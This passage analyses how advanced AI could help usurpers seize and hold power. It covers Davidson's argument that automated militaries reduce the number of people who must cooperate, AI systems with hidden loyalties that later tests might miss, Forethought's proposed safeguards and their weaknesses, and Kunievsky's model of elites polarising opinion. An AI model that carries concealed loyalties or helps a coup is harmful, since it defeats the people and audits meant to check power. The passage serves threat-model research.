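Sufficiently advanced AI and robots might also help a usurper hold power by doing work that would otherwise require people's cooperation. In the AXRP interview, Davidson described a coup in Ghana after which much of society refused to cooperate, and the officers eventually returned to a more democratic government. Soldiers could seize buildings, but they still needed other people to run the country. Holding power is the last of the six steps, and persuasion helps little with it.

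If robots and drones obey a central system, the pivotal people in a coup may be the engineers who train it, the officials who approve it and whoever decides whose orders it follows, rather than battalion commanders. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 100 people, each of whom has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody refuses is about 0.6 per cent. If only three such people control the machines, the chance is about 86 per cent.

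Targeted persuasion might matter most when armies are partly automated, because a few technicians or officials could then decide what a large force does. Plotters have to win over many soldiers when an army has few machines, but they may not need to win over anyone if it is fully automated and the system is already loyal to one person.

Davidson thought this was a more direct route for a head of state than for a company. A president can openly claim that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. A company would have to hide the loyalty it had built in, and might fear that a better test would expose it years later. It would also have to build that loyalty into hundreds of different weapons and control systems, some of which other contractors would inspect. He was unsure whether this was technically possible.

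### What defenders can do

If AI helps people seize power, it could also help others stop them. Davidson argued that it might not, because the plotters may have much better AI than everyone else or may already have decided who controls the machines. In the second case, even citizens with excellent AI could not install it in the army's drones.

Defenders are in a better position when the only danger is persuasion. An official's staff can use their own AI to check a claim, and officers can agree in advance on how to confirm an order. Monitoring can also make exposure more likely. If the chance of each approach being reported in the earlier example rose from 5 per cent to 10, even the stronger persuader's chance of success would fall from 35 per cent to 12. But the same monitoring protects bad governments against justified opposition, and a president planning to seize more power may control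 it himself.

Spreading authority protects against persuasion without requiring anyone to read people's messages. If plotters needed 12 of the 20 people instead of eight, the stronger persuader would succeed 21 per cent of the time. The rules for blocking an order also matter. Plotters have to win over all five officials if any one of them can block an illegal order, but only one if all five must act together to block it.

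Forethought recommends that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces should develop their systems with AI from several independent companies. It also wants developers to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and outside auditors to check it for hidden loyalties. AI's strategic and general intellectual abilities should be available to many people, including legislators and oversight bodies, so that nobody has a large private advantage. Using several providers would also make the shared-adviser scenario less dangerous, because officers would receive conflicting advice.

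These measures have weaknesses, several of which Forethought acknowledges. During a constitutional crisis, lawyers may disagree about which orders are legal. A single conversation about winning over legislators looks much like ordinary lobbying, so a system may detect misuse only by comparing many conversations, if at all. A powerful leader may also remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that other powerful people would resist some of these changes, and that many potential usurpers would act only if they had an easy opportunity. This seems reasonable for opportunists but less reassuring for a leader who has planned for years and appointed the people who are supposed to object.

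### Dividing a public to make it easier to steer

An elite that can persuade the public cheaply may not want everyone to agree. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies but does not know which policy it will want next. Changing public opinion costs money, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. In this model, a single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to 50–50, because it can then win a majority for either side with a small, cheap shift.

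Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving opinion by 10 points costs 1, moving it by 20 costs 4 and moving it by 40 costs 16, and that getting the policy it wants is worth 5 to the elite. The elite currently wants a policy that 70 per cent of people support, but there is an even chance that it will want the opposite next year. If it does nothing now, it may have to pay 4 next year to move opinion by 20 points, an expected cost of 2. Lowering support to about 63 per cent now reduces the expected total cost to about 1.3, so the elite spends money to weaken support for a policy it wants today.

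If 90 per cent of people support the policy, the elite does not try to change public opinion, since reversing that majority would cost 16 for a benefit of 5. If AI cuts all persuasion costs to a quarter, reversing it costs only 4, and the elite gains by dividing the public in advance, lowering support to about 77 per cent.

Competition between elites can reverse this result, because a rival can also easily win over an evenly divided public. At the original costs, a rival who values the policy at 5 will pay to move opinion by at most 22 points, so support above about 72 per cent is safe for the moment. Kunievsky calls such areas "semi-lock" regions. With two elites alternating in power, cheaper persuasion can therefore increase or reduce polarisation.

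In the model, polarisation means only how close opinion is to an even split, not how much the two sides dislike each other. The model also assumes that opinion stays where the elite puts it. Most of the AI's effect in the British experiments faded within months, so an elite that wanted to keep a country near 50–50 might have to keep repeating its persuasion.

Mass persuasion can also make targeted persuasion easier, although Kunievsky does not model insiders. In a parliament of 101 members, a government with 70 supporters loses its majority only if 20 of them desert. If a more divided electorate leaves it with 52, two desertions are enough, so each deputy is far more valuable to a briber, as in Barzel's 1972 no-confidence vote. Targeted persuasion can also make mass persuasion easier. If millions of people get their political information from one AI model, a state or party that won over the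 few people who control its answers could reach those millions without building its own audience.
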